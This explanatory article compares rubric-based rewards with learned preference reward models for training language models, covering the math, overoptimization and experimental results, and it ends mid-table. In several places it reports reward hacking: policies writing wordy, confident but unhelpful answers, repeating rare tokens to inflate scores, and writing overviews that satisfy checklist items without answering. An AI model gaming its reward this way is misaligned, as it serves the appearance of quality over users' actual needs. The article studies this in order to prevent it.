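# Rubric rewards and learned preference reward models as training signals for language models

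## Training on a reward and the preference model that supplies it

Large language models first learn by predicting the next word in a large body of text. Developers then train them further so that they answer a question instead of continuing it. In much of this later training, the model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward by running unit tests on a piece of code or comparing the result of a calculation with the known one. Such a program can't judge whether a letter of condolence is tactful, or whether an explanation of a blood test would help the patient who asked for it.

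A developer who wants to train on such tasks has two main options. The first is to learn a score from comparisons. People, or another language model, pick the better of two answers, and a network called a *preference reward model* learns to predict the picks. The second is to write down what makes an answer good. This list is called a *rubric*, and each item on it is a *criterion*, such as that an answer about a patient's symptoms identifies the condition as an emergency. A second language model, the *judge*, checks an answer against the criteria, and a rule combines its verdicts into a *rubric reward*.

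Much of the case for rubrics rests on complaints about preference comparisons. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, points out that developers need many comparisons, and that these express what people want only in the aggregate, so developers can't adjust the weight of a single standard. The preference model can also learn to reward accidental features of the preferred answers, such as length and formatting. Judging these complaints requires knowing how a reward changes a model during training and how developers build a reward from comparisons.

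### How a reward changes a model

*Post-training* is the training that follows a language model's first stage, in which it learns to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows its effect with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been trained to predict text, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about Jeb Bush, John McCain, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through post-training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

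Lambert divides post-training into three methods. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Preference fine-tuning, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the model on people's preferences between whole answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses programs that can check code and arithmetic.

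The model under training is the *policy*, written π. For a prompt x, it assigns every possible answer y a probability π(y|x). In each round of reinforcement learning, the policy samples answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward r(x,y) gives each answer a numerical score. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make answers that score above some baseline more probable and those that score below it less probable. The next round starts from the updated policy, so the answers that the reward has to score keep changing during training.

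Left to itself this procedure would chase reward at any cost. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from the model it started as, π₀:

maximize E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows large when the policy often writes answers that the starting model would rarely write. The number β sets how heavily this movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is accurate only on the kinds of answer it was trained on, so the policy should stay near them, and without the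 penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

The objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

To see why, let Z(x) be the sum of the right-hand side over all possible answers, and call the normalized distribution π\*. Taking logarithms gives r = β·log(π\*/π₀) + β·log Z(x). Substituting this for r turns the objective for a given prompt into β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive and equals zero only when π equals π\*.

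Training multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. An answer that the starting model would never write stays at zero probability whatever its reward. Suppose the starting model gives a curt answer 90 percent of the time and a thorough one 10 percent, and the rewards are 0 and 1. The thorough answer's probability rises to about 12 percent with β = 5, 23 percent with β = 1, 86 percent with β = 0.25, and more than 99.9 percent with β = 0.1. When β is small, a modest difference in reward almost entirely determines which answer the model gives, even if the worse answer has the higher reward.

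There are too many possible answers to compute Z(x), so practical algorithms only approach the solution. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network of about the policy's size to predict the expected reward, and uses that prediction as its baseline. Two newer methods recur in the rubric experiments.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which rearranges the solution to express the reward in terms of the ratio π/π₀. This lets DPO train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the most weight on pairs that the policy's implied reward ranks in the wrong order.

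*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in that paper) and scores them. It then subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The group's mean serves as the baseline, so GRPO doesn't need a second network to estimate one. The scores can come from a program, a preference reward model or a rubric.

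### From comparisons to a score

The first step is to collect pairs of answers. The starting model writes two answers, A and B, to each prompt, and a rater marks the better one. Raters can also rank more than two at a time. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, they ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on that model, reports that shuffling them into one dataset made the reward model overfit within a single pass. Lambert explains that OpenAI fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their loss.

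The next ingredient is a formula that connects scores with choices. Nearly everyone uses the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the chance that A beats B at p(A)/(p(A) + p(B)). If one writes each strength as e raised to a score r, this becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The formula treats choices as noisy measurements of a single underlying quality. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and as the gap between scores grows, the higher-scoring answer's chance of winning approaches 1 but never reaches it.

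The scores come from a network. Developers usually take a language model that has already been through instruction fine-tuning, remove the layer that predicts the next token, and put in its place a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into one number. They then adjust the whole network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average of

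−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the raters' choices. Say the network gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 1.0. The difference of 1.0 means the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 0.73. If the rater did pick A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater picked B, which had a predicted chance of only 0.27, the loss is 1.31.

| Score of A minus score of B | P(A beats B) | Loss if A was chosen | Loss if B was chosen |
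|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Each pair pushes the two scores with a strength equal to one minus the probability that the network gave to the actual choice. That strength is 0.27 in the first case above, where the push widens the gap between the scores, and 0.73 in the second, where it narrows the gap. A pair that the network already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore changes it very little. Developers commonly make only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting, then freeze the network and use it as r(x,y) in the training objective.

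### What the comparisons leave open

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 101.0 would predict the same choices as 2.0 and 1.0. The amount added to the scores can vary from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same choice probabilities and the same best policy. A poem that scores 2.0 is therefore not necessarily a better answer than a reply to a tax question that scores 1.0, and a score above zero does not mean that an answer is acceptable. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had to shift each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero before they could compare the models.

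This is harmless for training, since the policy only chooses among answers to the same prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group average anyway. It matters more to someone interpreting the score. When every sampled answer to a prompt is poor, the least poor one still ranks first, and its score doesn't show that it is poor.

A more serious gap is that the label records which answer won but not why, so the network learns whatever predicts the choices. Suppose raters care about accuracy, and the accurate answers in the data tend to be longer. A network that rewards length will then predict most of the choices about as well as one that rewards accuracy. Only pairs in which the accurate answer is shorter can distinguish the two, and there may be few of them.

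Raters often mark the strength of a preference on a scale, but most pipelines also discard this information and record only which response was chosen and which was rejected. Meta's Llama 2 was an exception. Its developers subtracted a margin inside the loss, so that a strong preference required a wider gap between the scores. Lambert reports that the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing smaller gains from it at larger scale. A single score also has to combine tone, accuracy and safety, as well as the judgments of raters who disagree about how to weigh them.

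The preference model's training pairs also tend to cover the best answers poorly. The pairs usually come from the starting model, so they show the kinds of answer that this model tends to write, while reinforcement learning is meant to produce answers that it rarely writes. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of rubric rewards, stresses how scarce very good answers are under the starting model. If, for example, one sample in a thousand is excellent, about one pair in five hundred contains an excellent answer, but only one in a million contains two. A dataset of 100,000 independently drawn pairs would most likely include no pair of excellent answers. The preference model then has to rank the best answers by extrapolating from comparisons between ordinary ones, and the later part of the policy's training depends on that ranking.

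Developers can collect new comparisons during training. *DeepSeekMath* notes that an old reward model may no longer be good enough for the current policy, and describes a loop that retrains the reward model on new samples mixed with 10 percent of the earlier data. Zhang and colleagues remark that such updating is slow and expensive when people have to supply the labels.

More preference data of the same kind yields diminishing gains. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how much true quality a policy can gain from M comparisons when its KL divergence from its starting point is at most K. In their model, the quality of each possible answer is drawn independently from a normal distribution, and the gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). The logarithm appears because choosing with the help of comparisons resembles picking the best of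 a number of random draws, and the expected best of many normal draws rises very slowly with their number. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit set by the data by a factor of only about 1.4. The practical advice is to increase K in step with log M, since a smaller K leaves information in the comparisons unused and a larger one lets the policy exploit errors in the reward.

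Their experiments support the formula. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 pairs, smaller models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from the labels, and the formula accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results. A model also judged quality, so it is unclear how closely results with human raters would follow the same curve. The limit from M holds for any method of extracting a score from the comparisons, so a better preference reward model cannot overcome it. That limit does not cover a rubric written by someone who knows medicine, because the rubric adds knowledge that was never in the comparisons. By the same argument, the limit from K would apply to a rubric as well.

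### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Training optimizes a *proxy reward*, which stands in for a quality that nobody can score directly. Preference reward models and rubric rewards are both proxies. To check whether a proxy still tracks quality, researchers need a *reference judgment*, a stronger or independent assessment that is not used in training. Human raters can supply it, but they are expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided that expense with a synthetic set-up that many later studies copied. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters to label 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. Because the large model could score any answer at any time, they could track the proxy and reference scores together. Papers in this line of work call the reference the gold reward, but it is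 not ground truth, because the large model makes errors too. A proxy that shares those errors will look better than it is.

The general worry about proxies predates language models. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. Gao and colleagues quote the popular version, known as *Goodhart's law*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

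Its mildest form requires only random error. If the proxy equals the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, then selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for quality and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is on average only 1 point above average in true quality. True quality still rises with the proxy, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of noise alone can never make quality fall. They did see quality fall, so the errors of their proxies must have had some other structure.

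That pattern, in which continued training raises the proxy reward while quality, by the reference judgment, stalls or falls, is called *overoptimization*. Aouad and colleagues use the word only when quality falls. Lambert separates it from overfitting, with which newcomers often confuse it. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy may earn high proxy reward even on prompts it has never seen, but the proxy no longer matches the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same pattern in DPO-type methods, which don't use a separate reward model.

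In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training earlier. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the policy was no better by the reference judgment than one trained without the penalty. Gao and colleagues note that this finding may depend on their particular settings. If it holds more widely, a larger β can limit the damage from a bad reward, but any further improvement requires a better reward.

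*Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns a policy proxy reward without serving the intended goal. Lambert's examples include wordy, confident but unhelpful answers, and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise a reward model's score. Reward hacking overlaps with overoptimization but is not the same thing. A policy that learns to fool the judge on some prompts is hacking the reward, but it is not yet overoptimized if its answers are still improving on average.

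Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal treatment of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. When the policy may choose among its options with any probabilities, a proxy that doesn't rank all policies exactly as the true reward does is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward provides no training signal. They also found that a proxy that leaves out some terms of the true reward is usually hackable. A rubric that covers only some of what matters is such a proxy, so the result gives no reason to expect a short, careful rubric to be immune. The theorem shows that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, but it doesn't establish how large the loss is or how easily ordinary training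 finds that change.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition of reward hacking that is closer to practice because it starts from a base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's own behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy lowers the true reward below the base policy's. In the paper's traffic example, the true reward is the negative of everybody's total commuting time, and a driving policy counts as hacking if it makes that time longer than it is with typical human drivers. A preference reward model that predicts choices well on the starting model's answers meets the correlation condition, but optimizing against it can still make the true reward worse than the starting model's. This definition of hacking is stricter than overoptimization, since a policy that has passed its peak true reward but still beats its starting point has overoptimized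 but not hacked.

Advocates of rubrics say that written criteria are easier to interpret than a learned reward model and harder to exploit. Zhang and colleagues call rubric rewards more interpretable and "harder to game" than Bradley-Terry models, but concede that it was "still unclear" whether, and how, rubrics reduce overoptimization. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, a proposal for generating rubrics from preference pairs, connect the two claims by arguing that a single unexplained score is opaque and that its opacity exposes it to reward hacking. But a target can be easy to read and still easy to exploit, so the claims need separate tests. One is whether quality keeps rising for longer with a rubric than with a preference reward model as the policy is trained to raise its score. The other is whether a rubric is a clearer target that people can inspect and correct, or only moves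 the optimization pressure onto an incomplete list that reflects its writers' values.

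## How a list of criteria becomes a reward

A rubric reward depends on who writes the criteria, how the judge checks them, and how its verdicts combine into one number. Developers make these choices separately, so two rubric rewards can behave quite differently in training.

### Written rules before rubric rewards

Developers trained models on written rules before they used the term "rubric rewards". In 2022 DeepMind built a dialogue model called Sparrow around 23 rules, such as not pretending to have a body. People tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule and then recorded whether it had. DeepMind trained a network on these records to estimate the chance that an answer broke a given rule, and used that estimate in the reward along with the score from a preference reward model.

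Anthropic's Constitutional AI, also from 2022, replaced human labels about harmful content with a list of written principles. A language model first criticized and rewrote its own answers using a principle. Later, a model read a principle and two answers and picked the answer that fit the principle better. A preference reward model learned from those picks, so in reinforcement learning the principles influenced the policy only through that model's scores.

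OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a more direct route. During GPT-4's RLHF training, OpenAI added a reward from what it called rule-based reward models, which were GPT-4 prompted to classify answers without worked examples. The classifier took the policy's answer, a human-written rubric and, optionally, the user's prompt, and returned a category. In OpenAI's example, the rubric is a multiple-choice list with four options: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style (such as evasive or rambling), an answer with disallowed content, and a safe answer that does not refuse.

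The reward for a category depended on the prompt. OpenAI could reward refusals on prompts that asked for harmful content and reward the model for not refusing on prompts known to be safe. An early version of GPT-4 declined to say where to find cheap cigarettes, while the later version suggested tobacco shops and duty-free stores. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82 percent less often than GPT-3.5, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the rubric.

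### One rubric for all prompts or one for each

OpenAI's refusal rubric is a *fixed rubric* because the same list applies to every prompt of a certain kind. Most recent work uses a *per-prompt rubric*, which lists what a good answer to one question contains.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a fixed rubric with rubrics specific to each prompt. The fixed rubric had four criteria: the answer is free of factual errors, covers every essential part of the question, is concise, and meets the user's practical needs. It trained a worse policy than the per-prompt rubrics did. They explain that generic criteria miss the requirements of the particular prompt and the mistakes people commonly make on it.

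A per-prompt rubric also supplies the judge with knowledge. To apply the criterion "free of factual errors" to a question about kidney stones, the judge has to know the facts. But a judge with no medical knowledge can check one of the sample criteria that Gunjal and colleagues wrote for their rubric generator, which requires the answer to identify a non-contrast helical CT scan as the most sensitive way to detect stones in the ureter. Writing a separate rubric for each prompt does add up to a lot of criteria. Their medical dataset has about 155,000 for 20,166 prompts, far more than anyone is likely to read through.

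### Writing the criteria

Experts are the obvious people to write the criteria. Clinicians wrote some 48,000 of them for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 conversations about health, or nearly ten per conversation. Few training sets can match that. *ClinAlign* (2026), a paper on training medical models, attributes the lack of a scalable method to the scarcity of clinician-written rubrics and the cost of clinicians' time.

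The cheaper alternative is to have a language model write the rubric. A model that sees only the prompt has to work out the right answer, and any mistake it makes becomes a requirement. Developers therefore often add a reference answer, from an expert or a stronger model, and ask the writer model to turn it into criteria. Gunjal and colleagues did this and asked for 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, but the writer models produced an average of 7.5.

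A reference answer can support only the criteria it covers. One question in the science dataset asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (presumably emulsifiers) might affect solubility. The reference answer is one sentence stating that ethanol dissolves it better, and only one of the rubric's seven criteria comes from it. The writer model had to base the other six on the question and its own knowledge, and it copied the garbled word into a criterion with the second-highest weight.

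Detailed references bring a different problem, because rubrics based on them can penalize acceptable answers. In one medical example, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer is about 150 milliequivalents, and the rubric makes that figure an essential criterion. A judge that applies the rubric literally will mark down an answer that argues for another dose, even if a physician would accept it.

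A model can also write rubrics from pairs of answers. In *OpenRubrics*, a model contrasts preferred answers with rejected ones and drafts hard rules, which are explicit constraints, and principles, which are less tangible qualities. The method then discards rubrics that fail to reproduce the recorded preference, so the resulting list is readable but still depends on the old comparisons. Zhang and colleagues instead give the rubric-writing model very strong example answers.

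The model that writes the rubrics can also be trained, with a reward when its rubrics lead a judge to the preferred answer. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports that training it this way with reinforcement learning raised accuracy at predicting preferences but lowered the fidelity of the rubrics. Evidently, a rubric can lead a judge to the preferred answer without describing well what the task requires.

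Rubric writers tend to want criteria that are atomic, specific and self-contained. An *atomic* criterion makes one demand. "Names the condition and recommends emergency care" makes two, so a judge limited to yes or no cannot record that an answer did only one of them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that judges often credit such a criterion when the answer meets only part of it. A *specific* criterion names the fact or action it requires, so that an answer cannot pass by merely mentioning the topic. A *self-contained* criterion includes everything the judge needs to decide whether an answer meets it.

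Model-written rubrics often don't meet this standard. In the bicarbonate example, one criterion requires the answer to identify a formula and apply it, and another requires it to give the patient's weight, pH, carbon dioxide pressure and bicarbonate level. Splitting them would turn two criteria into six, each of which would need a weight.

A well-phrased rubric can still omit a requirement or include an irrelevant one. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that either flaw can make the final reward misleading, even when the judge's written feedback reads fluently.

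### Judging an answer

The judge can check each criterion in a separate call or the whole list in one call. Separate calls prevent a good impression on one criterion from influencing the verdict on the next, but there are many more of them. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt during training. With an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt, separate checks would require about 120 calls per prompt, compared with 16 if the judge checked each answer against the whole list at once.

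The judge usually gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. People can check such a verdict easily, but it doesn't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. A graded verdict allows partial credit. The judge can give a score, or developers can use the probability the judge assigns to the word "yes", as OpenAI did in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024).

A few lines of code can check some criteria without a language model, such as whether an answer stays under 200 words or contains valid JSON (a common data format). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the simplest case of a rubric reward. It has one criterion with a weight of 1 and uses a program as the judge.

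For many criteria, the judge has to read the answer to find a value, such as a recommended dose, but checking that value only takes a comparison. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) separates verifiable criteria, for which the judge extracts a value, from fuzzy ones, for which it assigns credit. The method also trains the judge, because mid-sized models often handle long instructions and structured output badly. Several frontier models score sampled answers, and the median of their marks on each criterion becomes the target. The smaller judge earns reward for well-formed output and for matching the targets. The trained judge is also a learned component, and it can inherit errors that the frontier models share.

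Most judges only read the answer, which is a weak way to count its words or test any claims in it about itself. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* describes a judge that can also use tools to gather evidence before it decides.

### Combining the verdicts

Mahmoud and colleagues give a general formula for the weighted sum that many rubric rewards use. Each criterion k has a weight w(k). The weight is positive if the criterion describes something good and negative if it describes something bad. The verdict g(k) is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds for the answer, and 0 if not. The reward is

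R = [ Σ w(k)·g(k) over positive weights + Σ |w(k)|·(1 − g(k)) over negative weights ] / Σ |w(k)| over all weights

Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. An answer earns the absolute value of the weight for each positive criterion it meets and each fault it avoids. Dividing the points earned by the sum of all the absolute values gives a reward between 0 and 1.

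Suppose a man writes that he has crushing chest pain that spreads to his left arm, and asks what it could be and how much aspirin to take. A hypothetical rubric for this prompt has three criteria: the answer gives the correct diagnosis (+5), tells him to seek emergency care (+3), and gives the wrong aspirin dose (−4). The absolute values of the weights add up to 12.

| Answer | Diagnosis (+5) | Emergency care (+3) | False dose (−4) | Reward |
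|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and emergency advice, no false dose | yes | yes | no | 12/12 |
| Diagnosis only | yes | no | no | 9/12 |
| Diagnosis, emergency advice and a false dose | yes | yes | yes | 8/12 |
| Emergency advice only | no | yes | no | 7/12 |
| Diagnosis and a false dose | yes | no | yes | 5/12 |
| Empty answer | no | no | no | 4/12 |

The empty answer earns 4/12 only because it doesn't give a false dose. The diagnosis and emergency care criteria are *presence-based*, which means they reward an answer for containing something. The dose criterion is *absence-based*, which means an answer satisfies it by leaving something out, so an empty answer always satisfies it. An answer that gives the emergency advice and a false dose would score 3/12, less than the empty answer.

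The free 4 points do less harm in training than they seem to, because they are added to the plain sum of weights for every answer to the prompt. Without them, the full answer, the answer with the diagnosis and the false dose, and the empty answer would have plain sums of 8, 1 and 0 instead of 12, 5 and 4. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the shared addition, and divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the division by 12. Both sets of numbers give these three answers standardized scores of about 1.40, −0.56 and −0.84. Normalization matters when people compare scores across prompts, or when the training algorithm does not standardize within a group.

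The sign of a weight has to match the wording of its criterion. "States a false dose" with a weight of −4 and "does not state a false dose" with +4 produce the same reward. In the bicarbonate rubric, one fault has a weight of −1 and begins "Does not mention the risks", so the criterion is met when the answer is deficient. For the weighted sum, Gunjal and colleagues say they word faults positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", and give them a positive weight. Mixing the two conventions would reward the policy for the fault. In the data that Mahmoud and colleagues used, all the weights are positive.

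A weighted sum also lets an answer's merits offset a dangerous error. In the table, the answer that gives a false dose but gets everything else right scores 8/12 and beats the answer that only tells the man to get emergency care. Raising the weight of a false dose could make it disqualifying, but a longer rubric would offer more points to outweigh it. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* replaces the plain sum with a ranking. It ranks answers by the number of hard rules they satisfy and uses graded scores on softer principles only to break ties. If the dose were the only hard rule in the example, an answer with a false dose would always rank below one without.

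Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum *explicit aggregation* and compare it with *implicit aggregation*, in which the judge reads the answer with the whole rubric and returns one overall rating. With implicit aggregation, nobody has to choose numerical weights, but the judge's own weighting is hidden, so a reader can't tell from the rubric and the rating which criteria the answer failed.

### Ties and saturation

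If all the sampled answers to a prompt get the same reward, GRPO gives each a standardized score of zero, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Exact ties are rare with a preference reward model because its scores can take almost any value. They are more likely with a rubric of yes-or-no verdicts, since ten criteria of equal weight allow only eleven possible scores.

Ties become common as the policy improves. Suppose each sampled answer has a 95 percent chance of satisfying the whole rubric, independently of the others. In a group of 16, all the answers then get full marks 44 percent of the time. If the chance is 99 percent, this happens 85 percent of the time. When every answer gets full marks, the rubric is *saturated*, meaning that the answers may still differ in quality, but not in ways that the criteria measure. Ties also occur when a rubric is so demanding that every answer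 scores zero.

Near-ties cause a different problem. If 15 answers in a group of 16 receive the same reward and one receives less, GRPO gives the lower one a standardized score of about −3.9, however small the gap. So when nearly all answers are perfect, a mistaken verdict on a trivial criterion pushes the policy as hard as a dangerous error would.

Graded verdicts break some ties, but the resulting score differences may be noise. Developers can also drop prompts whose answers no longer differ in score, or write more demanding criteria, before training or as the policy changes.

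### *Rubrics as Rewards*

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, presented their experiments at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. They built a medical dataset and a science dataset, each with roughly 20,000 prompts. About half of the medical set concerns diagnosis. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science rubrics, both with access to reference answers from the underlying question collections. *ClinAlign* objects that the medical set consists mainly of exam-style questions and is not grounded in the expertise of practising physicians.

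Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for 300 steps, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For explicit aggregation, they labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake), and set the weights by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. For implicit aggregation, the judge saw the rubric and rated the response from 1 to 10.

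They trained two baselines without a rubric. In Direct-Likert, the judge rated the answer from 1 to 10 without any guidance. In Reference-Likert, it rated the answer by comparing it with the reference answer. They also tested Qwen2.5-7B without further training and its publicly released instruction-tuned version.

Implicit aggregation did best overall. Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains over Direct-Likert of up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A relative gain of 31 percent would raise a score of 20 to about 26. Its advantage over Reference-Likert was small but consistent. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but potentially brittle and hard to tune.

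The HealthBench result calls for some caution because HealthBench scores answers against rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. A policy that had learned to satisfy how this judge reads a checklist would do well on the test for that reason alone. Mahmoud and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, later chose GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge in their study of reward hacking. The gain is much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which has fixed correct answers and so largely avoids the problem.

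A second experiment helps separate the rubric's contribution from the reference answer's. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, which have clinicians' rubrics, and tested on 1,000 others. All the rubric rewards in this comparison used implicit aggregation.

| Training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4 |
| Rating with no guidance | 23.9 |
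| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Clinician-written rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9 |

Compared with an unguided rating, showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, a rubric written without the reference added 8.1, and a rubric written from it added 12.0. The weakest rubric variant scored 32.0 and the reference-based rating 31.7. That gap of 0.3 points on 1,000 prompts hardly supports Gunjal and colleagues' claim that even this variant significantly surpasses the reference-based rating. There is stronger evidence that turning a reference answer into criteria produced a better reward than showing it to the judge whole. Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference did about as well as rubrics by clinicians, which helps anyone who can't afford clinicians but can obtain reference answers.

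The details of the rubric had a modest effect on the score. The full rubrics led to a score of 37.2, and rubrics with only the essential criteria to 34.9. Removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2, and removing the labels that mark importance raised it to 38.8. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models write poor pitfalls because writing good ones means anticipating which mistakes a policy will make. The choice of model to write the rubrics also had a modest effect. Without reference answers, rubrics from GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2, and those from five other models to scores between 31.1 and 32.7. Larger models did not always write better rubrics, as those from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to a higher score (31.9) than those from the 32-billion-parameter version (31.1).

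Rubrics also helped weaker judges. Gunjal and colleagues took 3,027 answers that clinicians had approved and had o3 write a worse version of each. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest judges gained the most. The test somewhat favours rubrics, because o3's instructions suggested changes such as deleting a safety warning or a dosage, which a criterion can easily catch. When judges of different sizes supplied the training reward, the rubric's advantage over an unguided rating ranged from 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter judge to 0.1 points with a 14-billion-parameter one. With GPT-4o-mini, the advantage was 2.6 points, a relative gain of 10 percent.

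Gunjal and colleagues criticize trained preference reward models for overfitting to length and formatting, but none of their baselines is a policy trained against one. Their gains of 31 and 7 percent measure how much a rubric adds to a prompted judge. They don't show whether a rubric would beat a score learned from comparisons.

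## Models trained on each reward, compared

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) comes close to a direct comparison, which would train the same policy on the same prompts and change only the reward. Viswanathan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on preferences from a checklist and on preferences from two highly ranked reward models, then tested the results on five benchmarks. The policy trained with the checklist did best on tests of following detailed instructions, and a policy trained with one of the reward models did best on tests of general conversation.

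### Checklist feedback

The prompts were 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and chatbots. For each one, Viswanathan and colleagues wanted a list of yes-or-no questions that an acceptable answer would pass in full. They used a *candidate-based* method, in which four small Qwen2.5 models first answer the instruction with varying success. The larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then reads those answers, lists the ways an answer could fail, and gives each item a weight from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these checklists by hand with ones a model wrote directly from the instruction. Across 50 instructions, they preferred the candidate-based checklist 56 percent of the time and the direct one 38 percent. The largest difference was in atomicity, which they scored at 90 for the candidate-based lists and 68 for the direct ones.

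In early runs, the trained policies sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. An overview can touch on every checklist item without doing what the user asked. Viswanathan and colleagues considered this reward hacking and added the same criterion to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. It requires the answer to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and to match the tone of the instruction. Because it combines two demands, it breaks their own rule that criteria should be atomic. They give no figures for how common the overviews were before or after the change.

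The 72-billion-parameter model rates an answer from 0 to 100 on each criterion 25 times, and the average becomes the score for that criterion. If code can check a criterion exactly, such as whether the text contains three commas, a program also returns 0 or 100, and the method averages that result with the model's score. The answer's reward is the weighted average of its scores on all the criteria.

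The policy generated two answers to each prompt, and the one with the higher reward became the preferred answer. The researchers kept the 40 percent of pairs that differed most on at least one criterion and trained on them with DPO. For comparison, they repeated these steps using scores from each of two reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (Skywork below), with 27 billion parameters, and ArmoRM, with 8 billion. Here they kept the 40 percent of pairs with the widest gap in the reward model's scores. A further control used a single overall score from the 72-billion-parameter judge, without a checklist.

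| Benchmark | Before training | Checklist | Skywork | ArmoRM | Same judge, no checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 |
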